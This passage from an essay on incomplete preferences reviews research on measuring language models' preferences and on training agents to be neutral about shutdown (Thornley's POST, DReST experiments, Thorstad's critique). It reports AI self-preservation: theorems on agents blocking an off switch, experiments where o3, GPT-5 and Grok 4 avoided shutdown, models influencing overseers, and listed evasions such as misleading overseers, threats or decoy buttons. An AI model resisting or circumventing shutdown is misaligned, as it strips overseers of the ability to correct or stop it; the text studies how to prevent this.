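| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% |

A machine with five objectives would need help with almost every choice. With two objectives whose scores are normally distributed and equally spread out, limiting the weight on each objective to between 0.25 and 0.75 lowers the share of choices with gaps from 50% to about 30%.

If asking carries a penalty, a machine that is certain of a person's utility never asks her, even if she makes no errors, because her answer would give it no new information. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for sending messages. In the earlier example of an uncertain machine, deferring to someone who makes no errors gained half a point over doing nothing, so deferring would still be worthwhile with any smaller penalty.

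A machine can also ask too often because its developer benefits. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the machine proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. If a patient on A− would accept either A or A+, such a machine might propose A first and A+ later. This takes two messages instead of one, which benefits a company that charges for use.

### What forced choices reveal about language models

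In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of forced comparison to study the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They used 500 outcomes, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to say which it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the outcomes in the opposite order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

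They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean and a variance, and fitted these to the choices. The model treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent. They report that choices became more orderly as models became more capable:

- *Confidence.* Larger models chose the same outcome more consistently when the wording or order changed. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness.
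- *Transitivity.* In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time.
- *Fit.* The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.
- *Lotteries.* The utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself.
- *Open questions.* Asked, for example, which painting it would save from a fire, a model in the largest group named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

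These results are good evidence that larger models' answers aren't random, but much weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues mention preferential gaps when they define their terms, but a model may answer only "A" or "B", and neither answer can indicate a gap.

Confidence is a poor substitute because it can be low when preferences are complete and high when they are incomplete. A system that adds the two scores and breaks ties at random will show no confidence between plans A and B, although its preferences are complete. A system that compares plans by dominance would choose A every time if its programmer made it apply a fixed weight of 0.7 to health whenever neither plan dominates, so its preferences would look more complete than the first system's.

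The rarity of cycles is more informative, but only about gaps that a model settles differently on different occasions. The patient with a varying weight always chooses A+ over A, chooses A over B half the time, and chooses B over A+ 20% of the time, so these three choices form a cycle about 10% of the time. A model with many such gaps would probably produce cycles more than 1% of the time. But many sets of three contain few close conflicts, and a model that settled its gaps with a fixed weight would never produce a cycle.

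The accuracy of the fitted utilities doesn't rule out gaps either. Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy after reducing each frequency to a label for the outcome chosen more often. The patient chooses A+ over A 100% of the time and over B 80% of the time, but both results are labeled "A+". The average of her two scores then predicts every label correctly, apart from exact ties, even though her preferences have many gaps.

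The same reasoning applies to the most widely quoted finding, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate from utilities fitted to choices between different numbers of lives. A fitted curve yields a rate whether or not the model has one, just as the patient's forced choices imply that a point of health is worth exactly a point of autonomy. The finding may still reveal a worrying tendency in the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model regards ten lives in the United States and one in Japan as equally good.

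Researchers could look for gaps with a sweetening test that keeps the frequencies. They would need five comparisons, and the patient's results would be as follows:

| Comparison | How often she chooses the first |
|---|---|
| A and B | 50% |
| A+ and A | 100% |
| B+ and B | 100% |
| A+ and B | 80% |
| B+ and A | 80% |

No set of independent utilities, whatever their means and variances, can produce this pattern. The two 100% results require all four plans to have very little noise compared with the improvements. With so little noise, A+ and B+ couldn't both lose a fifth of the time to plans that are level with A and B. The exchange-rate experiments already vary quantities in small steps, so researchers could adapt them to test whether one more life reliably settles a choice between two numbers of American lives but leaves a choice between American and Japanese lives almost unchanged.

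Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings fit language models' choices better than a single ranking does. We would expect this result if a model had several utilities and weighted them differently on different occasions.

But even a clear pattern wouldn't prove that a model has gaps in its preferences. A model that unreliably applied a single correct exchange rate between the objectives would produce the same frequencies, because an error in the rate makes no difference when one option is better on both objectives. Letting the model answer that neither option is better would provide more evidence, especially if it still gave that answer after either option was slightly improved. Researchers would also have to check that the answer matched the model's behaviour in tasks where its choices had consequences.

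## Training agents with deliberate preferential gaps to accept shutdown

An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, while one that prefers to be shut down has a reason to misbehave until people switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals well. He proves three theorems that suggest this is difficult. Two of them assume completeness, so he later proposed deliberately giving agents preferential gaps.

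### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

In Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
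- It doesn't mind probability moving between options it is indifferent between.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem doesn't assume completeness, and its conclusion doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way.

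The second theorem shows why agents with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. Thornley imagines an agent that can run for a short or a long time and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For any given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are complete and it has no preference between two runs, it must be indifferent between them, so adding one fact to either run would make it prefer that run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. It lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in at least 30 it prefers one shutdown time to the other.

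The third theorem, which also assumes completeness, suggests that patient agents will often spend time and energy interfering with the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or runs tomorrow without discovering anything. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and then shutting down. It would therefore give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

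### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A *trajectory* is the whole course of an agent's states and actions until it shuts down. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. This has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
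2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in trajectories of equal length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. No improvement, however large, can close these gaps, unlike those in the care-planning system. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

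POST leaves the agent's other goals open. The agent could want to make as many paperclips as possible and still have no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent that does what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to train than either, because it is simple and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences. He also argues that exploitation need not push agents to fill their preferential gaps, because they can make a plan and stick to it.

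### Choosing when the length is uncertain

Outside a simple test, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Its options are lotteries over trajectories of many lengths, and POST alone doesn't determine how to rank them. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply what he calls *Neutrality+*. The agent works out its expected utility for each possible length, supposing that it will run for that length, and adds these up. It ignores how likely each length is:

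V(X) = Σ E(*u* | X, length *l*), summed over all lengths *l*

Suppose the fact-finding agent will shut down after either one day or two, and its utility is the number of facts it discovers:

| Option | Chance of two days | Facts if one day | Facts if two days | Expected facts | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Block the button | 90% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |
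| Leave the button alone and build a search tool | 50% | 2 | 14 | 8 | 16 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts blocks the button, because this makes the more productive two-day trajectory more likely. The neutral agent doesn't, because blocking leaves it with one fewer fact at each trajectory length and it places no value on the extra chance of a second day. It builds the search tool instead, so it is still willing to invest in the future.

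Dominance would be enough to rule out blocking the button, since leaving it alone is better at both lengths. But dominance leaves a gap between leaving the button alone and building the tool, because building the tool is worse over one day and better over two. The sum closes this gap by using an exchange rate between lengths, with a fact in a short trajectory worth the same as a fact in a long one. When every option leaves some chance of every length, ranking by the sum leaves no gaps, and Thornley says such agents' preferences are complete in deployment. Gaps remain only between options that don't share the same possible lengths.

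This way of ranking lotteries violates independence. Suppose one option gives a 90% chance of a long trajectory with 10 facts and a 10% chance of a short one with none. Another gives a 90% chance of a short trajectory with 10 facts and a 10% chance of a long one with none. Each has a sum of 10. But in an even mixture of the two, the expected number of facts given each length is 9, so the sum is 18. The agent therefore strictly prefers a coin toss between the two options to either option alone, even though it ranks them equally. The sum also gives a very unlikely length as much weight as a likely one, unless the agent's utilities for that length are small.

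Neutrality+ also doesn't rule out every kind of interference. If blocking the button used no resources, the agent would have no preference against doing so, and if blocking also helped it discover more facts at each length, it would block the button. The argument that neutral agents allow shutdown therefore depends on resistance using resources. Resistance usually will use some, at least time and energy.

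The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown, if doing so improved its results no matter when it was shut down. A defender of the proposal can reply that exact copies would also be neutral about when they are shut down, and that a neutral agent wouldn't accept worse results to hide what it was doing. This makes the problem easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

### A reward for varying the length

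Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably train agents to choose randomly, because if an agent can always tell which state it is in, some policy that never randomises earns the maximum reward. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore have the agent repeat the same task several times without remembering earlier attempts, and reduce its reward when it chooses a trajectory of the same length as in an earlier attempt. They call this "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST.

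In their tests, agents collect coins on a small grid. On attempt *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*

Here *N* is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length. The discount λ is between 0 and 1.

Let λ be 0.9, with two possible lengths, and suppose the first attempt was long. On the second attempt, *i* is 2, so (*i* − 1)/*k* is 0.5:

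- If the agent chooses a long trajectory again, *N* is 1 and the multiplier is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95.
- If it chooses a short one, *N* is 0 and the multiplier is 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05.

An agent that chose a long trajectory every time would see its multiplier fall to about 0.20 by the 32nd attempt. Alternating would avoid this, but the agent can't tell the attempts apart, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more attempts also gets the highest possible score on two measures:

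- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. For each length, divide the expected coins by the most it could have collected, multiply by the probability of that length, and add the results. An agent that picks each length half the time, and collects everything in short trajectories but half of what is available in long ones, scores 0.75.
- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(*l*) · log₂ P(*l*). With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0.

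### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents on nine grids. On one of them, an attempt lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more, and the most valuable coin within reach is worth 2 in a short attempt and 3 in a long one. The researchers report that the agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and needed few more attempts than agents trained on an ordinary reward. This showed that the researchers' reward works as intended, but the agents were far too simple to resist shutdown in any meaningful sense.

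Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

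A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time, so these agents still favoured one length on many grids. Their higher usefulness was a surprise. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting.

The latest version of the study also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one better than the other at each length. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost never chose the worse trajectory of either length.

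A harder test used another 500 prompts to check whether this training would carry over to uncertain trajectory lengths, which the training had not included. In these prompts, the model could make a longer trajectory more likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered the score it would get at each length, as blocking the button does for the fact-finding agent.

| Model | Probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
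|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620, 0.297 | 59.4%, 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.418, 0.227 | 53.0%, 0.0% |

The models moved in the direction the theory predicts, without any training on such choices. But a neutral agent should never give something up to influence its shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability between a fifth and a third.

The researchers also ran control tests to check whether the models had learned the right rule. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at each length, was close to indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and was weakly against it when it lowered both kinds of score. This fits Neutrality+, but confirms that the rule permits some interference. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at each length, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion.

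An earlier version of the study used Llama-3.2-3B and described the interference more explicitly. The model could influence a human overseer to gain a higher expected reward, and the training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. In all these tests, the models chose between described options with stated scores. An agent with a long task and real access to its own controls would first have to recognise that it was facing such a choice.

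### Whether random choice shows a gap

An agent may choose at random because it has a preferential gap or because it is indifferent. The sweetening test can distinguish the two, and the results from Llama-3.2-3B come close to such a test. In 1,000 test prompts, the best long trajectory was worth 1 to 25 coins more than the best short one. The model chose the long one 436 times and the short one 564 times, and its average neutrality was 0.966, so its choice must have been close to even on most individual prompts. It also never chose the worse of two long trajectories. If it had been indifferent at one number of extra coins, it should have chosen the long trajectory whenever there were more, so this pattern fits a gap.

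There are two other explanations, however. The reward divides each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected at that length, so the best short and best long trajectories earn the same before the discount. The model may have learned to maximise its share of the available coins and to break ties at random. Its choices between certain trajectories would then look exactly like those of an agent with gaps, but its choices between lotteries might not:

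| Option | Chance of a long trajectory | Coins if short | Coins if long | Expected share | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Block the button | 95% | 5 | 10 | 0.975 | 15 |

At most 10 coins are available at either length. An agent that maximises its expected share blocks the button, while an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves it alone. The 500 prompts with uncertain lengths can't distinguish between these agents, because influencing shutdown lowered the score at every length, so both would have refused to do it.

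The other explanation is that the agent cares about the reward itself. Training rewards a coin toss more than always choosing either length, so such an agent would strictly prefer to randomise. This resembles the liking for mixtures that complicated the experiments on people. The agent's preferences would be complete, and it might stop randomising if it realised that nobody was discounting its reward any more.

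Thornley says only the agent's behaviour matters for shutdown. That seems right, but these explanations predict different behaviour after training. Researchers could test them by offering the agent options that are better at one length and worse at another, and by telling it that its choice won't affect any reward.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. In one of his examples, an attempt lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An agent with an ordinary reward will often press the button and collect both available coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins it could collect in a longer trajectory. The loss therefore has no upper limit, yet both agents get the highest usefulness score, because that measure compares each trajectory only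 with others of the same length.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay his taxes. This person reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer longer trajectories, and more advanced agents with that preference might resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues rely on Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and say they will test this in future work.

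The gridworld example overstates the drawback in one respect. The agent there tosses a coin because it can choose with certainty how long it runs. When the length is uncertain, it maximises the sum. In the earlier example, this led it to build a tool that raised its expected number of facts from 7 to 8, while blocking the button would have raised it to 8.4. But Thorstad is right that running for longer is often both useful and harmless. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral cleaning robot wouldn't spend a minute recharging just to gain another day of work. Its designers would have to arrange the charging themselves or make it part of the robot's task.

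Whether the training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would resist is weak, at least for cases that would end in catastrophe. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request gives the agent new information, because people who urgently want to stop it may have seen a danger that it missed. An agent that cares about what people want may also care whether it obeys them, which would violate the theorem's condition that the agent doesn't mind having manipulated the shutdown button.

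He also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested. Newer models have replaced these models, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

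These points count against treating the theorems as predictions, but they are weaker objections to the proposal, because it is meant to protect people if an agent turns out not to care what they want. Such an agent would have no reason to treat a shutdown request as more than an obstacle.

### Giving shutdown instructions strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic order instead of a preferential gap. They treat shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and give each option a variable that records whether the machine shuts down. The machine can set this variable to 0 to block its shutdown or to 1 to shut down. They require that blocking always be dominated when a person has told the machine to shut down.

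If the machine valued obeying as much as 100 facts, it would disobey for 101, but if obeying had strict priority over its task, it would not disobey for any number of facts. Strict priority therefore answers one of Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, that the dislike might be too weak when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity.

His other doubt is that the dislike might be too narrow, and strict priority wouldn't fix that. An agent could mislead the people in charge, make threats, build a decoy button or create a version of itself that ignores the real button. Developers can't train against every method individually, and an agent that gives absolute priority to obeying may still not classify a new method as disobedience. Trajectory length is much easier to measure than disobedience.

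The order of priorities also has to include more than obedience. A machine whose first priority is never to disobey an instruction could achieve this by preventing anyone from giving one. It would also give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely, unless its designers allowed some risk of disobedience.

A single agent can't fully satisfy both proposals. Obeying a shutdown instruction usually leads to a shorter trajectory than disobeying it, and POST rules out any preference between the two. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent stops because pressing the button shuts it down, and the agent has no reason to spend resources on interfering. Designers who want some of the protection of strict priority could rank any trajectory in which the agent leaves the button alone above every trajectory of the same length in which it interferes.
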